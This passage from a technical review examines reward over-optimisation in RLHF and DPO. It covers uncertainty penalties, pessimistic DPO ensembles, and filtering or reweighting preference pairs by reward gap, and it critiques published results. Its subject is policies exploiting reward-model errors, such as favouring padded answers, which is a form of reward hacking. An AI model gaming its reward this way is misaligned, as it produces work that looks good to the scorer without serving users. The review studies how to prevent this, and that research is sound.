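Perfect scores would give 0.88, and the reference model starts at 0.48. When 20% of models make the error, averaging works well even though m is biased, because the flawed response's average reward is only 0. When 80% do, both rules leave the policy worse on average than before training. The worst-case rule looks better here than it would in practice because no model underrates a good response. Real errors are also correlated, which limits the benefit of averaging, as Afrin and Shihab's covariance formulas describe.

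### Cheaper and less pessimistic methods

Zhang and colleagues estimate uncertainty from the reward model's last layer, so they need only one reward model. They trained policies on human preference data and compared the responses using GPT-4 together with human labelling. Policies trained with the uncertainty subtracted from each response's reward beat ordinary PPO in 50% of comparisons on summaries and lost in 30%. On dialogue they won 33.5% and lost 27%. They also beat policies trained with the same kind of penalty calculated from three smaller reward models, by 64% to 26% on summaries and 39.5% to 31% on dialogue.

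Zhang and colleagues argue, however, that penalising each response separately is too pessimistic. Suppose the data don't show whether people like or dislike formal language. Separate penalties lower the reward of formal responses in case people dislike formality, and of informal responses in case people like it, though these cannot both be true. This uncertainty creates no overall risk for a policy that produces equal numbers of each.

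AdvPO looks for a single worst plausible reward function for the policy as a whole. It measures the policy's reward relative to a set of acceptable reference answers, such as responses that annotators preferred. AdvPO beat ordinary PPO by 75% to 18% on summaries and 31% to 20% on dialogue. When PPO used the same reference answers, AdvPO won on summaries by only 55% to 39%, so much of the gain came from the references rather than from the treatment of uncertainty.

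Another method leaves the reward unchanged and limits how far the policy moves towards responses whose reward is uncertain. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiplied each response's contribution to the KL penalty by the variance of its reward. They trained 80 policies with this method and 80 with ordinary PPO, starting from GPT-2 and using ten reward models, and treated the scores of a larger reward model as the true reward. The average true reward was statistically the same for both methods, but the share of policies that ended up worse than the starting policy was 29% with ordinary PPO and 5% with the variance-weighted penalty.

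The benefit varied when model judges supplied the rewards. For Mistral-7B, the risk of ending below the starting policy fell from 36% to 7% with one judge, but only from 48% to 41% with another. Each judge gave a range of scores on a 100-point scale, and the midpoint served as the true reward, so errors in the judge's scores could not count against the policy.

The method helped less when the variances were similar across responses, as expected, because equal variances turn it into an ordinary KL penalty. Part of its effect may also come from a stronger penalty overall. Ordinary PPO used a fixed coefficient of 1, while the variance that Banerjee and colleagues assigned to a judge's range exceeds 1 once the range is wider than about 3.5 points.

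Evidence from outside language models is less directly relevant. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* reports that discounting rewards for disagreement among models and among annotators reduced hacking incidents by up to 93.6% in grid worlds, which are small simulated environments.

### Pessimism inside DPO

DPO has no separate reward to lower, but its implicit reward rises with the probability that the policy gives a response. Taking the lowest implicit reward in an ensemble of policies is therefore closely related to taking the lowest probability. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, used this relationship in a method called PEPO:

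1. Split the preference pairs into separate subsets of equal size.
2. Train one policy on each subset with low-rank adapters, using a DPO loss that fits the same preferences with a slightly smaller reward gap.
3. Give each response the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns to it, then rescale the results to sum to one.

The full formula also corrects for differences in scale between the policies, but the following example omits that correction. Suppose one policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40%, and another gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. The lowest probabilities for each response are 50%, 10% and 10%, which rescale to 71%, 14% and 14%. The combined policy therefore favours A, which both policies consider likely.

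The method can sample exactly even though nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible texts. It draws a response from one policy and divides the lowest probability that any policy gives that response by the probability that the chosen policy gives it. The result is the probability of accepting the response. In the example, the method accepts 70% of the draws. The researchers used a faster approximation for most experiments, which combines the policies at each token.

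On AlpacaEval 2.0, the win rate of ordinary DPO against the initial model rose for a few passes through the data and then fell sharply. PEPO, which used three policies for Llama-3.1-8B and two for the 7-billion-parameter models, had a win rate that rose and then levelled off. At the best point in training, it reached 76.1% on Llama, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for two other pessimistic versions of DPO. On Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. The guarantees for those two other methods depend on knowing roughly which model wrote the training responses, but the responses in this dataset came from many models, including GPT-4.

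Too many policies made results worse on two of the models, because each policy then learned from fewer pairs. Coste and colleagues had trained every reward model on all the data to avoid this problem.

The theoretical guarantee concerns how well the data must cover the possible responses. For a single prompt, the relevant quantity is

C = Σ π*(y)² / π_data(y),

where π* is the policy one hopes to match and π_data is the distribution of responses in the dataset. If the dataset matched the reference model in the three-response example, a policy that always gives the good response would have C = 1/0.49, or about 2. One that always gives the flawed response would have C = 1/0.01 = 100. The known bounds for ordinary DPO depend on the largest C of any policy, so rare responses matter even if no good policy would use them. PEPO's bound depends only on the C of the policy one hopes to match.

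Barla and colleagues proved this only for a finite list of prompts and responses, with no generalisation between them. The theorem also requires many more policies than the experiments used, for example 51 with 1,000 prompts, 10 responses to each and a 5% chance of failure. It also assumes that the labels follow the true reward apart from random noise. If annotators consistently preferred padded answers, every subset would contain that preference, and taking the lowest probability would not remove it.

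## Does it help to train on pairs with a clear reward gap?

The methods above use every preference pair as it stands. A developer can also filter the data before training, keeping only pairs in which one response scores clearly higher than the other. This often improves benchmark scores, but some researchers report gains from keeping the pairs with the smallest gaps instead. The experiments mostly measure final scores, not over-optimisation. Filtering for large gaps could even make over-optimisation worse, because the pairs with the largest gaps can include the reward model's worst errors.

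### How a gap filter works

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a scorer, such as a reward model, a judge that gives ratings, or a DPO-trained policy with its implicit reward.
2. Score both responses in every labelled pair.
3. Subtract the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score.
4. Sort the pairs by this gap, then keep, drop or reweight them.

A gap of −3 means that the scorer gave the response the annotator rejected a much higher score than the one the annotator chose. Sorting by the signed gap ranks such a pair among the hardest, while sorting by the gap's absolute size ranks it among the clearest.

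*RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026) combines several rules. It first drops pairs whose gap is negative and becomes more negative after a trial run on the full dataset. It then randomly drops some of the remaining small-gap pairs, mixes large and small gaps in every training batch, and adds a loss term that widens the gaps. Together, these steps raised win rates by an average of about five percentage points in models with one to three billion parameters. In the printed formula, however, the probability of keeping a pair falls as the gap grows, which contradicts the paper's description and would reduce the number of clear pairs.

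### Why clear pairs might help

Pairs with a clear reward gap should have fewer wrong labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators pick the worse response 45% of the time when the true gap is 0.2, but only 5% of the time when it is 3. Doubtful labels are common in public data. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, scored five open datasets with a separate reward model. In four of them, its scores matched the label in only 70% to 80% of pairs, though some of the mismatches must be the reward model's mistakes.

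Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, tested whether the reward gap predicts how reliable a label is. They had GPT-4 judge each of 512 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, 12 times. Among the 20% of pairs with the smallest gaps, GPT-4's judgements split between 6:6 and 9:3 on nearly 40%, and on those it matched the human label less than half the time. Among the 20% with the largest gaps, it was unanimous on more than half and matched the label 83% of the time.

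Another explanation is that hard pairs are too difficult for the model to learn. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, trained four models on ten different subsets of the data each and recorded when each model learned to rank each of 300 test pairs correctly. The order was similar across all 40 runs, so some pairs are consistently harder than others. In another experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters did best when trained on the easiest 64% of the data, while one with 14 billion did best on the easiest 81%.

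Hard pairs can also cause likelihood displacement, a problem specific to DPO in which training makes both responses less likely. This can happen because DPO's loss depends only on how the two responses' probabilities change relative to each other, so it still decreases if the rejected response's probability falls further. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, link this effect to pairs of very similar responses.

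### Why hard pairs might help

A model learns little from a pair that it already ranks correctly with high confidence. In DPO, the size of the update from a pair is proportional to σ(−gap), where the gap is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, under the policy being trained. This factor is 0.5 when the gap is 0, 0.12 when it is 2 and 0.02 when it is 4. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) conclude in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* that small-gap pairs provide the strongest learning signal, and add that the labels of these pairs are the hardest to predict and therefore carry the most information.

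One weakness of this argument is that the gap in the formula belongs to the policy being trained, but Qi and colleagues measure it with a different model that has already finished preference training. At the start of DPO, the policy equals its reference model, so every gap is zero and every pair has the same factor of 0.5. Another weakness is that a strong training signal may be wrong, because the factor approaches 1 for pairs with large negative gaps, and these include the worst labelling mistakes. Labels can also be hard to predict because the two responses are equally good. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and it leaves little to learn.

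### Results for clear pairs

Lin and colleagues trained an initial reward model on roughly 120,000 HH-RLHF pairs and used it to score the same pairs. They then trained new reward models on the pairs with the largest absolute reward gaps. They did this with three base models of 3 to 7 billion parameters and used PPO to optimise policies against the new reward models. They report that filtering improved the reward models and the policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4.

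One of their main measures for the reward models, "calibrated accuracy", estimates a model's accuracy from the size of its own reward gaps. Training on clear pairs could raise this estimate by making the model more confident but no more accurate. The GPT-4 win rates are better evidence, but they measure finished policies, so they do not show how quality changed as optimisation increased.

Lin and colleagues' theoretical argument is also weaker than it looks. It compares the loss from a single label with the loss averaged over many repeated labels. For one pair, the difference is (1 − p) times the reward gap, where p is the probability that people prefer the chosen response. They treat p and the gap as independent and conclude that larger gaps bring the two losses closer together. But in their derivation p is σ(gap), so the difference is zero at a gap of 0, rises to 0.28 at about 1.3, and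 falls to 0.07 at 4. This supports preferring very clear pairs to moderately clear ones, but not to near-ties.

Gao, Li and colleagues measured each pair's difficulty with models that had not been trained on it. Their method, Selective DPO, splits the dataset in half at random, trains a DPO policy on each half, and uses each policy to compute the DPO loss for every pair in the other half. It repeats this three times and averages the losses. A low loss means a large positive gap in implicit reward, so the pair counts as easy. The final policy trains on the easiest pairs, in order of increasing difficulty.

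On UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs rated by language models, they kept the easiest half. The filter raised AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates substantially, but the gain was much less consistent when Pang and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers:

| Base model | Experiment | Length-controlled win rate, DPO → Selective DPO | Raw win rate, DPO → Selective DPO |
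|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Original | 15.1% → 27.1% | 12.5% → 28.9% |
| Mistral-7B | Repeat | 5.1% → 3.9% | 4.7% → 5.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 18.2% → 24.9% | 15.5% → 25.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | Repeat | 9.4% → 8.9% | 16.8% → 30.4% |

In the repeat, Selective DPO nearly doubled Llama-3-8B's raw win rate but slightly lowered its length-controlled win rate, so longer answers may account for much of the gain. Gao, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours long responses. With an instruction-tuned version of the same model, the length-controlled win rate was 3.3% for Selective DPO and 19.5% for ordinary DPO. A score this low might reflect a failed training run more than a flaw in the principle.

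Gao, Li and colleagues argue that most of the hard pairs are not mislabelled. When they reversed the labels of the hardest 40%, performance still dropped once training reached those pairs. This rules out most of the labels being wrong, but they could still have been close to random, because reversing a group of labels that is half wrong leaves half of them wrong.

They also tracked the win rate during training, with the reward model ArmoRM as the judge. The win rate fell as training moved from easy pairs to hard ones, and a shuffled set of only easy pairs did about as well as a sorted one. Tracking the win rate comes closer to measuring over-optimisation than a single final score does. However, they did not plot it against KL divergence, so it is unclear whether the hard pairs pushed the policy further from its starting point or made it worse at the same distance.

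In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues (2026) separated difficulty from scoring errors by assuming access to an oracle, in effect a gold reward model. Easier pairs gave better results for reward models, DPO and GRPO, particularly with smaller base models. The easiest 20% often matched or beat the full dataset with a fifth of the training compute, and the advantage persisted when the researchers made the reward estimates noisy.

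This is the cleanest evidence that clear pairs can be useful in themselves, since an oracle's gap cannot be large by mistake. For the same reason, it does not show what happens when a real reward model gives a large gap to a pair it ranks wrongly. The noisy version is closer to that case, but random noise is less dangerous than an error that consistently favours one kind of bad response. The main comparisons measure performance after training, not how over-optimisation develops.

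### Results for hard pairs

Qi and colleagues found the opposite. They scored four datasets of 61,000 to 385,000 pairs with a Llama-3 model that had already been through DPO, and kept the 10% with the smallest implicit gaps. They used these pairs to train a reward model with 2 billion parameters and a policy with 8 billion. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were:

| Dataset | Smallest-gap 10% | Random 10% | Selective DPO, 10% | Full dataset |
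|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.1% | 18.7% |

The smallest-gap pairs beat a random sample by about one point on all four datasets. A raw win rate of 18% on the benchmark's 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the difference on any one dataset isn't convincing, but chance is less likely to explain the same result on all four.

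The results for reward models gave weaker support for replacing the full dataset. On RewardBench, selecting pairs with a small reward gap beat random selection for all four datasets, but beat training on all the pairs for only one. With the Skywork data, accuracy on reasoning fell from 83.5% to 61.4%. Selecting a tenth of the pairs by gap can evidently remove most of what a model would learn from a dataset about one kind of task, even if the average score looks acceptable.

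The comparison also put Selective DPO at a disadvantage. Gao, Li and colleagues had found that keeping too few easy pairs hurts performance, and they kept 50% of UltraFeedback rather than 10%. Qi and colleagues describe the method as using policy margins and reward-model uncertainty, which does not match the original procedure, so they may have tested a different method.

Training on fewer pairs may also help in itself. On Skywork, training on a random 10% of the pairs beat training on the full dataset by 1.5 points. Rafailov and colleagues found that many DPO runs perform best after a quarter of the data and then get worse, so a small subset can act as early stopping, whichever pairs it contains. Qi and colleagues report only final benchmark scores, so they cannot show how much of the advantage over the full dataset comes from shorter training.

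### Do different definitions explain the conflict?

The studies use the words "easy" and "hard" for different quantities:

| Study | Source of the gap | Pairs favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Reward model trained on the same pairs, absolute gap | Largest gaps |
| Gao, Li and colleagues | DPO policies trained on the other half of the data, signed gap | Largest gaps |
| Wibisono and colleagues | Oracle reward model | Largest gaps |
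| Qi and colleagues | Separate model that had already been through DPO, signed gap | Smallest gaps |

An external reward model's gap estimates how clearly one response is better, while the policy's own gap shows how strongly the policy already favours one of them. A pair can therefore be clear to judge but hard for the policy, for instance when one answer is obviously correct but the policy does not yet favour it. *Less is More* (2025) reports that the two kinds of gap are only weakly correlated, and that pairs with very large gaps under one reward model can be ambiguous under another.

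Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combined the two measures:

score = |external gap| − |policy's gap|.

A pair gets a high score when the reward gap between its two responses is large under the external reward model and small under the policy's implicit reward. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B were trained on the top 40% of about 60,000 pairs, mainly with SimPO, a relative of DPO whose implicit reward is the average log-probability per token. Selecting pairs with large external gaps or small policy gaps improved on random selection, and the combined score did best. It beat a random 40% by 2.5 and 6.2 points in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard, another benchmark of open-ended requests.

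These are again final benchmark scores, but they show that favouring clear labels and favouring pairs the policy has not yet learned are compatible. This resolves much of the apparent contradiction between studies that use external reward gaps and those that use the policy's own.

Selective DPO and Qi and colleagues disagree even though both rank pairs by signed implicit gaps and both use UltraFeedback. A possible explanation is that their scorers learned from different data. In Selective DPO, a small gap means that the rest of the dataset does not help a model predict the pair's label, which might indicate noise. When the scorer was trained on other preferences, a small gap might instead mean that the label contains information the scorer has not learned. Testing this would require swapping the two scorers while keeping the base model and the number of pairs fixed.

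Qi and colleagues ranked pairs by signed gap and selected the lowest 10%. If their scorer gave the rejected response the higher reward in 20% to 30% of pairs, as the reward model of Djuhera and colleagues did on most datasets, every selected pair would have a negative gap. The selected pairs would be those whose labels the scorer contradicted most strongly, rather than those with gaps near zero. Since training on them still worked, either the scorer contradicted fewer labels than that or many of the labels it contradicted were correct.

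In reinforcement learning with GRPO, "hard" often describes a prompt rather than a pair. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) measures difficulty by how often the base model solves a problem, and reports the largest gains, up to 47%, from the hardest examples. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), however, training on problems of medium difficulty raised three models' average scores on mathematics benchmarks by 0.5 to 1 point compared with training on the full dataset, while training on problems the model never solved lowered them by 1.1 to 11.2 points.

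Because GRPO scores each response relative to its group, the policy learns nothing from a group in which every response fails. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of 16 responses contains no correct one in 44% of cases. Hard problems are therefore useful as long as the model sometimes succeeds. A program can also check the answers to these problems, so a low success rate does not suggest that the label is wrong, whereas a small reward gap in a preference pair does.

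For open-ended prompts, *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) defines difficulty as a low average reward over several sampled responses. Training on the hardest quarter of prompts gave worse results than training on an equal number of easier ones, and adding the hardest quarter to the easier prompts did not improve results. Average reward does not measure the gap between two particular responses, so this result is not direct evidence about gap filtering.

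### How selection can over-optimise

Choosing pairs by their measured gap optimises against the scorer and selects for its errors, as best-of-n does. Suppose the true gaps and the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The 20% of pairs with the largest measured gaps then have an average measured gap of 1.98, of which 0.99 is error.

The filter can still improve the labels, even though ordinary noise exaggerates the gaps. In this model, if the same scorer decides which response in each pair counts as chosen, 25% of all labels are wrong, but only 5% are wrong among the fifth of pairs with the largest absolute gaps.

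Rare, large errors have the opposite effect. Suppose that the developer draws random pairs from the reference model in the three-response example and lets the proxy label them. The labels are then wrong in all pairs that combine the flawed response with another:

| Pairs kept | Share with a wrong label |
|---|---|
| All pairs with a non-zero gap | 3.9% |
| Largest 20% of gaps | 9.9% |
| Largest 2% of gaps | 99% |

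The proxy gives these pairs reward gaps of 3 and 4, compared with a gap of 1 between the good and the ordinary response. Requiring a larger gap therefore increases the share of training pairs that contain the errors that cause over-optimisation.

If human annotators label the pairs instead and correctly reject the flawed response, the same pairs have signed gaps of −3 and −4, and a filter that drops the lowest gaps removes them first. The developer then loses labels that could have corrected the proxy. Sorting by absolute gap would keep them, but it would also keep pairs that the annotators mislabelled and the scorer ranked correctly. Whether to drop pairs with large negative gaps therefore depends on whether the scorer or the annotator is more likely to be wrong about them.

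Huang and colleagues found an example in which an earlier version of their selection score favoured an error. The reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 above the correct one, while the policy favoured the correct answer by 5.5. The earlier version subtracted the signed gaps and gave 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so the pair was rated exceptionally valuable for training. With absolute values the score is 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. GPT-4 also agreed with more of the labels in the top 10% of pairs when the score used absolute values. The correction works only if the policy favours the right answer, because the pair would still score 6.2 if the policy favoured neither.

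Selection pressure also grows when developers build new pairs from many sampled responses. They often label the response with the highest reward as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) increased the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200 and found that DPO results on AlpacaEval 2.0 stalled or got worse. If rewards were normally distributed, the average gap between the highest and lowest would have grown from 2.3 to 5.5 standard deviations over that range, so the pairs would have become clearer by the reward model's scores.

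They then tried pairing responses from different positions in the reward distribution. Rejected responses about two standard deviations below the mean worked better than the lowest-scoring ones. Their fix is to take the chosen response from all the samples but the rejected response from only five, picked at random. The lowest of five normally distributed rewards is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 2.7 for the lowest of 200. Additional samples can then improve the chosen response without making the rejected one more extreme.

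The experiment comes close to showing over-optimisation through selection, because the proxy's gap widened while judged quality stopped improving. But Xiao and colleagues compared benchmark scores, not gold reward, and the fix changes only the rejected response, whereas over-optimisation usually comes from errors among the highest-scoring responses. The decline may have another cause, such as the policy gaining little from learning to avoid very poor responses that it would almost never write.

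### Using doubtful pairs differently

A developer who suspects a label can still train on the chosen response. Pang and colleagues first applied DPO to the clearer pairs in UltraFeedback, then used the 7,387 pairs with the smallest rating gaps for ordinary supervised training on the chosen response. Supervised training avoids likelihood displacement because it directly raises the chosen response's probability. In the final benchmark scores for Llama-3-8B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.4% to 14.4%, but the win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. Moving about half the pairs to supervised training lowered the AlpacaEval win rate to 3.8%, so the results depend heavily on the rating-gap threshold.

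Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, correct the label during training. Their method treats each pair as a mixture of three cases. The label may be right ("clean"), reversed ("flip"), or uninformative because neither response is clearly better ("tie"). It decides between them using m, the current policy's implicit reward gap in the direction of the label:

1. Subtract the running average of m from the pair's own m and divide by the running standard deviation, which gives z.
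2. Score the three cases as z for clean, −z for flip and −|z| for tie, apart from adjustable scaling factors and starting preferences.
3. Convert the scores into weights that sum to one, in proportion to the exponential of each score.
4. Combine three losses using these weights: −log σ(m) for clean, −log σ(−m) for flip, and log(1 + e^|m|) for tie, which pulls the gap towards zero.

With no starting preferences and scaling factors of 1, a pair at z = −2 gets a weight of 96% for flip, so training mostly reverses its label. At z = 0 the three weights are equal, and the method uses the ordinary DPO loss because no correction is clearly favoured. Training also begins with ordinary DPO, since the policy's gaps carry little information until it has learned from the data.

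Because z is relative to the average, it can be low even when the policy agrees with the label. If the average gap has grown to 2 with a standard deviation of 1, a pair with a gap of 0.5 has z = −1.5. The gap is positive, so the policy agrees with the label, but the flip case still gets a weight of 91% under the same settings. The adjustable starting preferences can reduce this effect, but z still depends on the average.

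Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO had an average win rate of 60.5% against ordinary DPO, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. But with the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, PLC-DPO's win rate was only 42.5% on one benchmark and 45.8% on another. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the Qwen2.5-7B results on AlpacaEval 2.0, PLC-DPO won 56.75% of comparisons with DPO, while ROPO, which combines a noise-resistant loss with filtering, won 56.5%. The difference was larger on the 80 questions of the Vicuna benchmark, where PLC-DPO won 61.25% and ROPO won 55%.

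Cho and colleagues also added reversed labels and artificial ties to the data, and report that PLC-DPO distinguished between them and remained stable. As in most of the filtering studies, they measured judged win rates after training, not gold reward as optimisation increased. Random reversals are easier to correct than labels that oppose a mistake the policy has already learned. If the policy has learned to favour padded answers, a correct human label against padding produces a negative reward gap, and PLC-DPO may reverse the label.

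## Can several reward models pick better training data?

A filter based on one reward model inherits that model's errors. A developer who trains several can use the average and spread of their reward gaps to decide which examples to keep, correct or reweight. The average is good at finding labels that are wrong by accident. Neither measure can detect a wrong label that matches an error all the models share. The methods with the largest measured gains in reward-model training also used information from outside the ensemble.

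### Ranking labels with ten reward models

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, shuffling the examples differently for each. For every pair of responses, they calculated each model's reward for the human-preferred response minus its reward for the other, then took the mean and standard deviation of the ten gaps. Lin and colleagues later filtered the same dataset using the gap from a single model.

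The mean gap was below zero for about 25% of the pairs, although all ten models had trained on those labels. To check whether the labels were wrong, the researchers sorted held-out pairs by mean gap and had GPT-4 label them. GPT-4's labels matched the human labels on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest means, 54.4% of pairs with means near zero and 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest means. If GPT-4's labels are correct, most human labels in the lowest group were reversed and those near zero were close to random.

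The researchers also trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. Models trained on the two tenths with the lowest means did worse than chance on held-out pairs, and those trained on the next two did about as well as chance. The other six tenths were useful, but the top tenth was not the best of them. When a model was trained on the top tenth, its training loss soon fell to almost zero while its validation loss rose, which suggests that it was learning superficial patterns.

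The spread was much less informative than the mean, as three of their example pairs illustrate:

| Prompt | Mean gap | Standard deviation | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to study for a test | −5.86 | 0.75 | Probably mislabelled |
| Help with a running routine | 0.003 | 0.22 | Near-tie |
| A singer's home address | 9.16 | 0.99 | Clear preference |

The near-tie has the smallest spread. Across the whole dataset, too, the standard deviation was stable in the middle of the ranking and rose towards both ends. Dropping the pairs with the most disagreement would therefore keep the near-ties and remove many of the clearest labels along with the wrong ones.

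Wang, Zheng and colleagues tried three ways of using the mean, where g is the new model's gap for a pair:

- **Reversing labels.** They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the pairs with the lowest means. Data that had made a reward model worse than chance then improved it.
- **Label smoothing.** The loss becomes −(1 − α)·log σ(g) − α·log σ(−g), which is lowest when σ(g) = 1 − α. With α = 0.1 the best gap is about 2.2, whereas the ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap grows.
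- **An adaptive margin.** In the form that fits the paper's description, the loss is −log σ(g − μ), where μ is the ensemble's mean gap. If μ is 3, a new model with a gap of 3 still has a loss of 0.69, as if it were undecided.

The margin pushes the new model towards even larger gaps wherever the ensemble's gap is already large, so it could also magnify the ensemble's mistakes.

On the original validation labels, the ordinary reward model and the one with only a margin peaked after about 4,500 training steps and then declined. Models trained with reversed or smoothed labels were more stable. The researchers then ran PPO without a KL penalty. Late in training, KL divergence from the reference model rose quickly and erratically for policies trained against the first two reward models, but steadily for the others. On harmful prompts, GPT-4 clearly preferred the policies trained against each of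 the modified reward models to the policy trained against the ordinary one. The improvement was smaller on 100 prompts that tested helpfulness. The steady rise in KL divergence is encouraging, but the researchers did not track true quality during training, so the experiment cannot show whether over-optimisation began later.

### Why an agreement filter keeps shared errors

Four invented pairs show what the mean and the spread can detect. Five reward models score each pair, and a positive gap means that a model agrees with the label:

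| Pair | Label | Gaps from five models | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct sum over incorrect sum | Right | 2, 2, 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 0.7 |
| B: sound legal advice over unsound | Right | 3, −1, 2, −2, 3 | 1 | 2.3 |
| C: unsound legal advice over sound | Wrong | −3, 1, −2, 2, −3 | −1 | 2.3 |
| D: padded answer over a better short one | Wrong | 3, 2, 3, 4, 3 | 3 | 0.7 |

The label on C is a careless mistake. The label on D is wrong because the annotators are biased towards long answers, and all five models learned this bias from them.

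A filter that keeps only pairs with a standard deviation below 1 keeps A and D. It removes the mistaken label on C, but it also removes the correct label on B and keeps the wrong one on D. Reversing every label with a negative mean works better, because it corrects C and leaves B unchanged. Neither rule fixes D, which would look like the most reliable label because it has the highest mean of the four.

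Filtering by agreement can reduce the share of wrong labels while increasing the share of errors that the models have in common. Suppose the models agree on 75 of 100 pairs, of which 70 are labelled correctly and 5 wrongly reward padding. Of the 25 pairs they disagree on, 15 are labelled correctly and 10 wrongly. Keeping only the 75 agreed pairs cuts the share of wrong labels from 15% to 6.7%, but raises the share that wrongly reward padding from 5% to 6.7%. Afrin and Shihab likewise warn that a disagreement filter can discard difficult cases and keep the confidently wrong ones that matter most under optimisation.

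As with PLC-DPO, reversing labels can undo a correction. If a careful annotator had labelled D correctly, all five gaps would be negative. The agreement filter would keep that label, but the reversal rule would reverse it, creating another example that favours padding.

### Giving uncertain examples more weight

Instead of discarding uncertain examples, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DORM*, give them more weight, as long as the reward model's prediction is close to the label. Their reward model has 12 billion parameters and predicts ratings on 12 attributes, so each label is a rating rather than a choice between two responses. The method first sets initial weights:

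1. Score each example several times with dropout, and let u be the variance of the predictions.
2. Divide the distance between the label and the average prediction by the range of the predictions, which gives q.
3. Set the initial weight to w⁰ = exp(u − γq), where γ controls the penalty for contradicting the label.

It then adjusts the weights to minimise

L_val(θ*(w)) + β Σ (w_i − w_i⁰)²,

where θ*(w) is the reward model that results from training with weights w, and L_val is its loss on a trusted validation set. The second term keeps the weights near their initial values.

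Retraining the reward model every time the example weights change would take far too much computation, so the method trains two copies side by side. One learns only from the weighted training data, and the other also learns from a trusted validation set. If the second copy fits a training example worse than the first does, the trusted data has made that example harder to fit, so the method lowers its weight. The method raised training time from about 2.4 to 3.5 hours per pass through the data.

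Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared 1,000 hard examples, whose two responses had similar human ratings, with 1,000 whose ratings they had corrupted with random noise. The hard examples had an average u of 0.23 and q of 0.34, and the corrupted ones had averages of 0.14 and 0.62. With γ = 1, chosen here for illustration, those averages give weights of 0.90 for the hard examples and 0.62 for the corrupted ones. About three-quarters of the difference in the exponent comes from q, the comparison with the label, and the rest from u, the uncertainty.

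Because q has the range of predictions in its denominator, the penalty is largest when the predictions agree with one another but not with the label. This means a correct label gets almost no weight if it contradicts a confident mistake by the model, while a wrong label that matches the mistake gets a weight of about 1.

Accuracy on RewardBench shows how much each stage contributed:

| Training method | Accuracy |
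|---|---|
| Equal weights | 85.3% |
| Initial weights only | 86.4% |
| Validation stage only | 89.1% |
| Both stages | 90.2% |

The first two methods used the 3,500 validation examples as extra training data, so the comparison is fair in that respect. Most of the improvement came from the validation stage. When an ensemble replaced dropout, the initial weights alone gave 86.1% accuracy, only 0.8 points above equal weights. Increasing the validation set to 10,000 examples raised the full method's accuracy to 91.5%.

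The better reward model also produced better policies. The researchers used it to label 40,000 pairs for DPO. A separate reward model rated the resulting policy above one trained on the equal-weights model's labels in 61.2% of comparisons. The researchers did not measure how quality changed with KL divergence.

To save computation, the researchers assigned weights to whole datasets, so their result is mainly evidence for a good way to mix five sources rather than to choose individual examples. During training, the average weight of HelpSteer2, a set of human ratings, rose from 0.26 to 0.32. The weight of OffsetBias, which was designed to counter common biases in model judges, fell from 0.16 to 0.06. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign of noisy or less reliable data. But labels written to contradict a common bias may also look unreliable when compared with data that contains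 the bias.

### Selecting the responses that models disagree about

Disagreement is a better reason to select an example when someone can then correct its score. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, built a method called UGDA on this idea. It keeps the responses with the most disagreement, the opposite of an agreement filter:

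1. Train three low-rank adapters as reward models on HH-RLHF.
2. Optimise a policy with PPO against their mean reward, and save its responses.
3. Keep the half of the responses with the highest variance in reward.
4. Of these, keep the half with the most influence on the policy, which leaves 25% of the original responses.
5. Have GPT-4 grade each one from 1 to 5, and convert the grade to the matching position in each adapter's own range of rewards.
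6. Train the adapters to predict the converted grades, then train the policy again.

Influence in step 4 depends on gradients, the directions in which training on an example would change a model's parameters. A response scores highly if its gradient points in nearly the same direction as the average gradient of preferred responses in a validation set.

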